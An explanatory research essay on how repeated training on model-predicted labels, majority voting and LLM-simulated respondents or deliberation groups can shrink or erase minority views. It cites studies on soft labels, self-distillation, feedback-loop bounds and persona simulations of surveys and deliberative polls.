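Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a question and a predictor has learned that split exactly. The developer could record the most likely answer, draw an answer at random using the predicted probabilities, or store the probabilities themselves.

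| What the developer records | Split after one round | Split after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Sampled answer | 70/30 on average | 70/30 on average, with more random variation |
| Stored probabilities | 70/30 | 70/30 if every model is calibrated |

Recording only the most likely answer removes the 30% at once, even when the predicted probabilities are correct. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare who could be doctors or nurses, with nothing in the picture to show which. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", labelling every new photograph "nurse" gives the highest accuracy. Always giving the majority answer to the 70/30 question maximises accuracy in the same way.

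Predicting labels from a description of each person can preserve some minority answers. Suppose three quarters of the population belong to a group in which 20% hold the minority view, and the rest belong to a group in which 60% do, so that 30% hold it overall. If each person is given the most likely answer for their group, the view is assigned to everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, or 25% of the population. That total is close to the true 30%, but the labels no longer show any disagreement within either group. A view held by 2% of the population would survive only if the descriptions identified a group in which it was the most common view.

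Sampled answers keep each view's share on average, so only sampling drift changes it, and that is slow when each question has 1,000 labels.

Training on stored probabilities, often called soft labels, avoids even the drift. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with a method that draws a new label from the annotators' votes at the start of each pass through the data. On average, both push the model in the same direction, but drawing labels adds noise, which is greatest where annotators disagree most. A label drawn for a yes/no question has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 70/30 split and zero for a unanimous vote. This noise can average out over many passes because each pass draws again from the original votes. If a developer draws each label only once and discards the probabilities, the next model cannot correct an unlucky draw.

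Stored probabilities preserve the split between views only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, across the cases where it gives a view 30%, about 30% of people should hold that view. In later rounds, the probabilities need to match people's views rather than the previous model's output, which would carry over that model's errors. A calibrated model can still lose detail. If half the questions split 60/40 and half split 80/20, a model that predicts 70/30 for all of them is calibrated on average, but its labels no longer show which questions are more contested.

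### Ratings crowd toward the average

When people answer on a numerical scale, the loss follows from the law of total variance:

variance of ratings = variance of the case averages + average variance within cases

A case here is all the information the predictor receives, such as the question and a description of the person. A predictor trained to minimise squared error learns to approximate the average rating for each case. Its labels therefore include the variance between case averages but not the variance within each case. If the predictor explains 30% of the variance in human ratings, the standard deviation of its labels is √0.30, or about 55%, of the human standard deviation.

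The loss is far greater at the extremes. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, about 4.6% of human ratings lie more than two standard deviations of the human ratings from the mean, compared with about 0.03% of the predicted labels. Even the best possible predictor with the same information would produce this result. The developer could restore the spread by having the model predict a distribution of ratings for each case and drawing the label from it.

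A second round need not reduce the spread further. The first predictor's labels depend only on information that the next predictor also has, so the next predictor can reproduce them exactly, and the spread stays at 55% of the human level. If each new predictor explained only 30% of the variance in its predecessor's labels, perhaps because the developer gave it different information, the spread would fall to about 5% by the fifth round.

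### A vote can remove the minority before training starts

Developers often ask several annotators about each item and keep only the majority's answer. If five annotators vote on each item and the population splits 70 to 30 on every item, the minority answer is kept for about 16% of items. An answer with 10% support is kept for fewer than one item in 100, and one with 2% support for about one in 13,000.

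Taking the majority answer from more annotators makes the loss of minority views worse. With 25 voters per question, a view held by 30% of people wins less than 2% of the time. A developer who pays for 25 judgments and keeps the majority's answer therefore preserves less of the minority view than one who asks a single random person for each question.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represented individual annotators in eight labelling tasks. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3 against the majority. More than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement when judging whether a text was positive or negative.

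Some of these annotators may have been careless. But in the positive-or-negative task, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The usual quality checks can add to the loss of minority views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practices, points out that standard agreement scores improve when a developer removes dissenting annotators.

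Still, not all dissent reflects different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied DICES, a dataset in which people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. They fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels to learn what that person considered unsafe. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful remark, which the instructions didn't settle.

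The researchers also found that most demographic groups had rules that marked some conversations as unsafe although the overall majority had called them safe. A majority vote discards both misreadings of the instructions and differences in values. But the rules could only count toward "unsafe", so this method would miss a minority that considered something acceptable when most people objected.

Keeping the distribution of votes avoids the loss at this stage, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this distribution is the right training target whenever annotators systematically disagree. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) provides some evidence that it helps. Annotators looked for arguments that leave a part unstated. They disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting pushed these toward the "none" category.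 A model trained on majority labels found 61% of the implicit cases, while a model trained on the distribution of votes found 71%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, found less benefit from soft labels. They had more effect on which comments the models and annotators agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

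Vote shares also leave out who gave which answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, because only these show whether the same people repeatedly dissent.

### When does a second round lose more?

Suppose a linear model predicts ratings as a weighted sum of its inputs, and the developer uses its predictions, without added noise, as labels for the next model. If there are at least as many examples as weights and the inputs aren't redundant, the labels completely determine the weights, so ordinary least squares recovers the same weights in every later round. Later models still miss whatever the first model missed, but they lose nothing more. In the earlier regression example, the error grew because the developer added new noise to the labels in each round.

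Regularisation changes this. It is a penalty that keeps a model simple, usually by pulling its weights toward zero. In ridge regression, a common version, one fit keeps this fraction of a pattern in the labels:

d / (d + c)

Here c is the strength of the penalty and d measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. Each refit applies the penalty again, so if one fit keeps 0.8 of a component, five fits keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

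The penalty shrinks the effects of rare traits more because those traits vary less across the data. A trait that half the population has varies about 13 times as much as one that 2% have. If the two traits are unrelated, a penalty that keeps 80% of the rare trait's effect keeps about 98% of the common trait's. After five fits, 33% of the rare trait's effect remains, compared with 91% of the common trait's.

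Suppose 60% of people with the rare trait hold a minority view, compared with 10% of everyone else. After five fits, the predictor gives people with the trait only about a 27% chance of holding it. If the penalty doesn't change the model's overall average, the view's total share of the stored probabilities stays at 11%, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. But if the developer then recorded only each person's most likely answer, the view would disappear from the labels, even for people with the trait, most of whom hold it.

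### Repeated self-distillation

Training a model on the predictions of an earlier model with the same design is called self-distillation. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses many rounds of this on the same inputs. In this setting, each round finds the smoothest function whose average squared error on the current labels is at most ε. The solution's weak components shrink faster than its strong ones, so it depends on fewer and fewer patterns.

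The shrinkage also gets stronger each round. The labels get smaller while ε stays the same, so the allowed error is a growing fraction of what remains. Once the average squared label falls to ε or below, predicting zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and the solution collapses to zero. If the labels record how far each rating is from the overall average, the model then predicts the average rating for everyone.

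Mobahi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen before about

(√(S/ε) − 1) / κ

rounds, where S is the average squared label at the start and κ is the ratio between the strongest and weakest components' d. If ε is 1% of S and κ is 3, at least three rounds are safe from complete collapse, though weak components shrink during those rounds too. If ε is exactly zero, each model reproduces its labels perfectly and nothing changes.

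A few rounds of training on predicted labels can be useful. In a small example that fit a curve to noisy points from a wave, the first rounds improved the fit, and later ones flattened the curve too much. Similarly, the accuracy of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose at first on new images and then fell. Their agreement with the original training labels fell as the rounds went on. These classifiers learned from full predicted probabilities, so storing probabilities doesn't by itself prevent compounding losses.

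### Too few examples for the model's size

A model with more weights than training examples can lose more in every round, even without an explicit penalty. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) studied this case in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, using a linear model, new inputs in each round and no noise in the model-made labels. The examples can't determine all the weights, so the fitting method picks the solution with the smallest weights. Any part of the old model that doesn't affect its outputs on the new inputs is therefore lost.

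In their simplest model, a pattern of strength s keeps s/(s + τ) of its size per fit, where τ is the number of weights per example, minus one. Strength is again the amount by which inputs vary along the pattern, with ordinary background variation set to 1. If there are twice as many weights as examples, τ is 1:

| Strength of the pattern | Kept per fit | Kept after five fits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 82% |
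| 4 | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |

Noise from the original human labels mostly lies in the weak patterns, so it fades quickly. If the main signal is strong, the total error therefore falls at first and rises later. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with moderate noise in the first labels showed the same U-shaped curve. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer.

They also offer a way to estimate from the first labelled dataset when to stop. The best stopping point by this measure could still come too late for minority views, because the process removes weak signals along with noise, and a view tied to a rare combination of traits may be one of those signals.

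### Losing the information that predicts a view

Some prediction systems first select the most useful input variables and discard the rest. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how repeated training on model-generated data can corrupt this step. The selection ranks variables by how closely they track the labels, and in later rounds those labels come from a model. If the selection drops a relevant variable, a model refitted on only the selected variables cannot use it, even if it is trained on real labels.

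When variables are uncorrelated, the average signal in the labels is multiplied by r/p each round, where r is the number of training examples and p the number of variables. With half as many examples as variables, about 3% of the signal is left after five rounds. The correct ranking may still hold on average, but it is hard to detect in a finite sample. When variables are correlated, the ranking can reverse, and a larger sample then makes the wrong choice more likely.

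Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables, using three methods of selecting variables. Under replacement, the selected variables moved away from those chosen with real labels, and predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels. Keeping half the labels real reduced the damage. Accumulation preserved the original selection best for two methods but was less reliable for the third.

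A developer predicting reflective judgments might similarly select which facts about a person to give the predictor. Suppose that having cared for a dying relative is strongly associated with the third view on the doctor question, but the selection drops this fact after a few rounds. New human labels would then restore the link only if the developer also selected the facts again.

### How much can human labels limit the bias?

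Taori and Hashimoto examine loops in which the dataset grows by m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples per round, all with inputs from the same source. They track a single statistic, such as the share of labels that express a particular view. A training method is "consistently calibrated" in their sense if the model's labels match its training data on that statistic to within δ on average, whatever the labels in that data are. If δ also doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias after any number of rounds is at most

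δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose the third view starts with 2% of the labels, and each model predicts it at a rate within half a percentage point of its share in the training data. If people supply half of the new labels in each round, the view can lose at most one percentage point in total, which leaves it with at least 1% of the labels. If people supply a fifth, the limit is 2.5 points, so the view could vanish. With no new human labels, there is no limit on the loss.

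Their image experiments show how much the results depend on δ. In one experiment, half the pictures were of dogs, and the first classifier assigned labels in close to the right proportions. After 90 rounds, the share labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset grew.

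The other experiment used pictures of activities, in categories where 60% to 80% of the human labels were "female". On average, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model labelled 90% of the pictures "female". Sixteen rounds later, that figure was 97% when 80% of the labels were model-made and 95% when half were. Most of the distortion came from the first model, before any feedback. In categories where most labels were "male", the share of "male" predictions rose.

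The dog classifier stayed stable although it always chose the most likely label. A model that fits every training example, including the unusual ones, can behave somewhat like a sampler. One intuition is that a new picture resembling a memorised exception gets the exception's label, so exceptions keep appearing at roughly the same rate. Taori and Hashimoto rely on earlier evidence for this behaviour in image classifiers, but it is still a conjecture.

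Researchers tried to produce the same effect in GPT-2 small by overtraining it on sentence completion. They measured repetitive text by the average number of quotation marks per completion. With ordinary training and beam search, this rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. With overtraining it ended at 0.8, but the model became much worse at predicting new text, with perplexity rising from 32 to 599. Ordinary training with a method closer to random sampling ended at 0.6 quotation marks, which makes sampling the more attractive fix.

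### Do the results apply to large language models?

If a developer supplies the questions and a fixed list of answers, a language model can't change either. But if the model also writes a reason for each label and the next model trains on those reasons, the reasons can become less varied, as other text can when models are trained repeatedly on model-generated text.

Exact refitting is less realistic because developers usually stop fine-tuning before a language model reproduces every training label. They may also start each round from the same pre-trained model. Such incomplete training probably acts as regularisation, but it would pull answers toward those the pre-trained model tends to give, rather than toward zero. A view that the pre-trained model already tends to give could then become more common from round to round, even if few people hold it.

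Large language models often have far more weights than a label dataset has examples, as in the theory of Wu, Yang and Sun, but their formulas assume a linear model with bell-curve inputs. A neural network can change which patterns it represents as it learns, and the researchers leave open whether this would preserve signals or speed up their loss. Mobahi and colleagues' analysis applies most directly to extremely wide networks, and only approximately to ordinary ones. Screening collapse matters mainly where a separate step chooses the model's inputs.

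Taori and Hashimoto's bound applies to any kind of model, as long as δ is small and stable. They note that nobody has shown that language models behave like samplers when producing their most likely output. In their beam-search experiment, repetition exceeded the limit they had predicted from the first model's error.

Asking a language model for probabilities doesn't guarantee calibrated ones either. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, prompts for a vote count or a particular annotator's judgment didn't consistently match the annotators better than a prompt for a single label. Some smaller Arabic models had more difficulty producing a vote count than a yes or no.

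Some evidence suggests that model-made labels do not consistently side with demographic majorities. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness and compared the results with the labels of individual annotators. The estimated probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group, and the favoured groups differed between datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

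This is reassuring about demographic groups but is little evidence about minority positions. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a text, at least 30% of them will disagree with any single label. When the dissenters are spread evenly across gender, race and education, comparing those groups will show no bias, even if the model predicts the majority label every time.

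## Do language models narrow people's considered views in a single round?

In most tests so far, the answers language models give in place of people vary much less than the people's own answers would, even before any model has trained on them. The models' answers cluster around one option, which isn't always the one most people choose, so a single round can also make a minority position look like the majority view.

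Reflection may itself reduce disagreement, so a model's predictions have to be compared with the views people hold after deliberating. In the running example, 88%, 10% and 2% are the shares in the second poll, after deliberation. If the third view had 5% support in the first poll, the fall to 2% would come from people changing their minds, and a model that predicted 2% would be right. The model would understate support for that view only if it predicted less than 2%.

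### What reflection does to disagreement among people

In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues analysed two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries answered 71 questions about safety and governance in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people from four countries answered 44 questions about generative AI. Control groups answered the same surveys without briefing or discussion.

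After deliberation, the variance of people's answers rose on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 (39%) and on 4 of the 44 in 2023 (9%). In the control groups, it rose on two questions in 2022 and one in 2023. Answering a survey twice therefore tends to bring answers closer together, even without deliberation. On the median question in 2022, variance fell by 4.0% with deliberation and 6.8% without it. In 2023, it fell by 9.3% with deliberation and 5.8% without it.

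Some participants who began by supporting a proposal more than another participant ended up supporting it less. The rank correlations that Goyal and colleagues report imply that, on the median question, about 38% of pairs had swapped order in this way after deliberation in 2022 and about 34% in 2023, compared with 35% and 31% in the control groups. The difference is small but appeared on more than 90% of the questions in both polls. A model that moved everyone toward the middle by the same proportion could match the new variance exactly and still be wrong about who holds the minority view.

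Variance is also a crude guide to whether a rare view survives. Suppose half of a population rates a proposal 3 out of 10 and half rates it 7, which gives a variance of 4. After discussion, 98% rate it 5 and 2% rate it 10. The variance has fallen to about 0.5, even though a minority now holds a position that nobody held before. The polls' variance figures leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. Deliberation reduced the share of such answers from 7.3% to 3.3% in 2022, but the comparison excludes the views those people formed.

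The wider literature is just as divided. Goyal and colleagues cite Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 80 papers and found that about as many reported more polarisation after deliberation as reported less. Goyal and colleagues also cite Cass Sunstein's 2002 finding that people who discuss an issue with like-minded others become more extreme. Deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, which makes like-minded groups less likely.

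Reflecting alone can make people's views slightly more extreme, even if later discussion brings them closer together. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants read about a policy and then spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing down their reflections, or reflecting with a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides. Those who wrote alone ended up with positions 0.14 standard deviations more extreme than those of people who watched the video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three, and the gap between the two members furthest apart shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. Each fall is statistically clear, but that doesn't establish that the three differ from one another. The researchers tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, so most gaps had room to shrink.

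Talking to a chatbot doesn't narrow people's views the way group discussion can. In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group chatted about travel. Among those who discussed policy, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. But the standard deviation of their views rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. The increase wasn't significantly different from the change in the control group. A developer who collected reflective judgments through chatbots could therefore get averages similar to those from group discussion but a different amount of disagreement.

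Whether people's views converge on reflection depends on the question, who is in the group and the kind of reflection. A developer therefore can't estimate how much disagreement will remain by reducing the disagreement in first reactions by a standard factor, and can find out only by polling people again after they have reflected.

### Three separate errors

A simulated population can have the wrong average, too little spread, or opinions that change in the wrong direction. Each error can occur without the others. Suppose people rate how acceptable the doctor's lie is from 0 to 10, with an average of 6 and some answers at every point on the scale. A model whose ratings all fall between 5 and 7 can have the right average but has too little spread. Or suppose people's average rating rose from 5 to 6 during deliberation. A model whose average falls from 9 to 6 ends with the right average, but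 its ratings changed in the wrong direction.

A modest human sample is enough to correct an average, but it can't restore views that the model never produced. A correction fitted to people's first reactions may also be useless for their considered views.

Most of the studies below prompt general-purpose models to answer as a described person, or persona. The predictor in a label loop would instead train on real reflective judgments and might do better. The studies are therefore better evidence of which errors to look for than of how large those errors would be.

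### Wrong averages

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave six models 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. The models' results differed from the survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, and the difference was 31 points for GPT-6-sol, the main model.

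The errors didn't consistently favour the majority. On five of the eight questions, the position with less support among people had even less support among GPT-6-sol's personas. For example, 39% of people surveyed preferred higher parental-leave benefits to more flexible work for parents, but almost none of the personas did, so a minority much larger than the 2% in the running example nearly disappeared in a single round. On the other three questions, most personas held the position that was less popular among people. About 44% of people preferred cash support for families to tax benefits, compared with 89% of personas.

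Without any persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the surveys. Giving it a persona with a sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding a life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. Sampling answers at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the most likely one also left the gap at 31, so the probabilities themselves were wrong. Sampling labels from them would therefore not preserve a minority's share. Survey respondents had chosen from longer lists of options, but giving the personas the same lists didn't close the gap either.

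The models' output also misrepresented which groups held which views. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol's output matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) expresses this kind of error as a human sample size. It compares synthetic data from six models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. One randomly chosen person was closer to the true population average than the synthetic data in 47.5% of cases, and the average of two people was closer in 60.8%. A sample of 16 people was significantly more reliable than the synthetic data.

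In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each considered view cost roughly $10 in wages, so collecting views from 16 people would cost about $160 per question. This is a cheap way to estimate an average, but it would often miss rare views, because a random group of 16 has a 72% chance of including nobody who holds a view with 2% support.

### Too little spread within groups

A model may get a group's average right but still give almost everyone in the group the same answer. The Korean study tested this with three environmental questions in their original form, where respondents picked their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas with the same characteristics did so 46% to 47% of the time. For the older GPT-4.1-mini, it was 51% to 93%.

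The rarest answers disappeared from the simulation. With nine options, people used all 36 possible pairs, while GPT-6-sol's personas used 19. On one question with eight options, people used all 28 pairs and the personas used 12. The survey had about 3,000 respondents and the simulation only 640, which explains some of the difference, but probably not this many missing pairs, given how varied people's answers were.

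*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared synthetic respondents with the people they were modelled on. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were given the characteristics and personal values of each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered. These profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, compared with 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

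Two distortions contribute to this. The models exaggerated the differences between profiles, so the variance between profiles was 2.4 to 3.2 times that in the human answers. They also removed most of the differences between people with the same profile. The published figures imply that about a third of this variation remained for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5-mini. A predictor that gives the average answer for each case would also lose the differences within a profile, but it would not exaggerate those between profiles.

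The two distortions can hide each other. By the same calculation, Gemini's total variance was almost 90% of the human level, so a check of overall spread would have missed most of the loss. Asking the models again didn't restore the missing differences between individuals, because repeated answers for the same persona had only 12% as much variation as the profile left unexplained in human answers.

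Unusual combinations of opinions disappeared too. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns it takes to describe a population's answers to all 15 questions. It took nearly ten for the real respondents and about five for the synthetic ones, so a synthetic respondent's views on one topic predict their views on the others better than a real respondent's do.

A minority position that no profile predicts therefore has little chance of surviving. The same is true when a developer records only the most likely answer for each group.

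In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that language models are likely to portray groups wrongly and to "flatten" them, meaning that variety within a group is lost. In studies with 3,200 participants, covering 16 demographic identities, they found both problems in four models. They also warn that naming an identity in a prompt can reduce people to that identity, which fits the exaggerated influence of profiles in the European data.

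Earlier work on political opinions found a similar loss. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated respondents' answers varied significantly less than the population's. According to Suchecki and Florès, the answers in that study also depended on the prompt's wording and on when the researchers ran it.

### Can models be fair to groups and still lose dissenters?

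Brown and colleagues found that three models agreed about equally often with annotators from different demographic groups, which seems to contradict these results. They conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

The task explains most of the contradiction. Each model gave a text one label per prompt, without playing a persona, and the researchers compared that label with every annotator's judgment. This test can detect a label that matches one group's judgments better than another's, but not flattening, which occurs when a model produces many answers on behalf of a group and they are all alike.

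"Minority" in that study also refers to categories such as "non-white", not to uncommon views. In one set of comments rated for toxicity, the 766 non-white annotators outnumbered the 296 white ones. The study's three models are also now old.

### Simulated groups that agree too much or too little

Reflective judgments often come from discussion, so a developer might have several models discuss a question and use their final answers as labels. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested groups of five model agents on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. Before and after the discussion, the agents answered the same questions as the human participants. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' full sets of answers.

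The human groups started at 18.8 and ended at 17.6. The model groups started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and ended slightly higher, at 6.8 or 6.9 depending on the instructions. Flechtner interprets this as reversing the human pattern. But the rise is small, and agents that start so close together have little room to converge. In most groups, the five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, which makes some similarity inevitable. Groups that combined different companies' models started at about 9.5, still half the human level.

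In a smaller test, Flechtner sorted the human participants' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent the outlook of one cluster. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. But each cluster got exactly one agent, however many people it represented, so the groups regained variety without reflecting how common each outlook was. People came to agree more on which policies they preferred and somewhat less strongly on the underlying considerations, whereas the agents came to agree more on the considerations, with no change in their agreement on policies.

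None of this was apparent from the quality of the discussions. The model groups in the main test scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of justification, respect and engagement, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. As with the generated images, each piece of output can look good even when the output as a whole has lost variety.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of language-model agents with human groups that had started from the same answers. Each group worked on a logic puzzle, deciding which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Each agent received one real participant's initial answer and then discussed the puzzle with the others. The agents all ran on a DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons longer before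 answering.

The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every human participant spoke. In it, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but another one, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same differences. The consensus rate across all 100 human groups, 24%, is misleadingly low because about a fifth of the participants never posted and the scoring counted their old answers as dissent.

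Chat-mode groups reached consensus mostly through discussion, since only 31% ended up unanimous when the agents couldn't see one another's messages. Under the same condition, 91% of reasoning-mode groups were still unanimous, because the agents had separately arrived at the same answer. Unanimity didn't mean the answer was right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

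Unlike a value question, a puzzle with one correct solution gives agents something to converge on. Shao repeated the exercise with a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and this time the simulation produced too little agreement. Students with and without experience of job hunting began with different opinions, and discussion closed about three quarters of the gap between them. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents narrowed the gap only about a quarter as much as the students did. With only 20 students in five groups, the result is tentative, but it suggests that simulated discussion doesn't always produce too much agreement.

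The Korean study suggests that the results can differ because a small change in prompt wording can determine whether a simulated minority changes its position. Each group had six agents, three on each side of a policy question, that debated for three rounds. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups moved from an even split to a clear majority. The results were nearly the same when the agents couldn't see what the others wrote, so most of the movement didn't depend on discussion. But adding one line to the prompt that restated an agent's initial position reduced the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides from 48% to zero.

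### Opinions that move the wrong way

A model can also mispredict what reflection changes. *Before You Poll with LLMs* uses data from America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 American voters in 2019. Five questions measured how people viewed supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10. After deliberation, hostility among the participants had fallen by 0.21 points. The researchers gave five models personas based on these people and had them answer before and after reading the briefing material:

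| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, DeepSeek V3's barely changed, and the other three models overstated the human change by a factor of five to seven. All five models' answers varied much less than people's did.

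The human participants had talked with their political opponents, while the models had only read a text. That difference doesn't easily explain the result of a control experiment, which replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both still reduced their hostility by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in people who had been through the whole deliberation. Simulated discussion didn't reliably help. It made GPT-5.1 move in the wrong direction on fewer questions, but increased Gemini's exaggeration from 6.5 times the human change to 18 times.

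Predictions in the wrong direction were also less common on ordinary policy questions. GPT-5.1 predicted the opposite of the human change on 12 of the 47 policy questions, compared with 4 of the 5 questions about the opposing party. A developer who tested a predictor only on policy questions could overlook the problem.

The Shin-Kori poll comes closest to a full test of predicted reflective judgments. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers behind the Korean study created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered once at the start, again after reading summaries of both sides' arguments, and again after three rounds of debate in groups of six. In another version, the prompt for the first round also stated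 the real person's first answer. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side:

| Respondents | First survey | After information | After discussion | After discussion, first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
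| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

In the ordinary debates, all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's conclusion, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny. Every model correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so a lack of information about the outcome wasn't the reason.

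The middle columns show that a model can move in the wrong direction and still end up close to the panel. After receiving information, the panel moved slightly toward resuming construction, while five of the six models moved away from resuming it. Two of those five, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash, had started far too high, so moving the wrong way brought them within a few points of the panel. On the second survey alone, they would have looked like the best predictors of the six.

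The panel's own figures barely change, but they exclude undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Across the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation had helped many people reach a position, and the smaller side also gained supporters. When the agents could also answer "undecided", 11% to 67% of them did so at the start, depending on the model, so the models were no better at reproducing this part of the process.

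When the real survey showed a clear difference between two demographic or political groups, the models identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. They did far better than in the general Korean surveys, and information about each person's party may have helped. Their estimates of support within a group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The simulation was simpler than the real event, which included expert presentations and a three-day session. But a longer debate might not fix how the agents responded to arguments. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the prompt attributed an argument to another participant than when it gave no source. When the prompt presented the argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81% to 93% switched.

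Restating people's real first answers in the prompt brought all six models closer to the panel's final result, and five of them ended with a majority for resuming construction. This improvement is weak evidence that the models can predict the effect of reflection, because the simulation mostly returned people's first answers. Where a person's real first answer differed from what the agent had said after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the side named in the prompt at least 88% of the time. Returning first answers worked fairly well here because the balance between the two sides hardly changed. On a question where deliberation had shifted the balance or created a new minority, the same method would have reported the views people held before deliberating.

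## Would the narrowing grow over several rounds of predicted labels?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains successive models on predicted reflective judgments, or on any other predicted value labels, and tracks what happens to minority positions. Any answer is therefore an inference from simple models and related experiments.

Models judge other models' output often enough to make such a loop realistic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers train the leading language models extensively for this task, partly because AI labs need it for their own work. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that runs on such judgments, in which a judge trains each round on preference labels that the loop itself produced. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with one type of label in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later. The paper attributes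 the fall to harder tasks. The labels also concern the quality of answers, so the result is only weak evidence about opinions.

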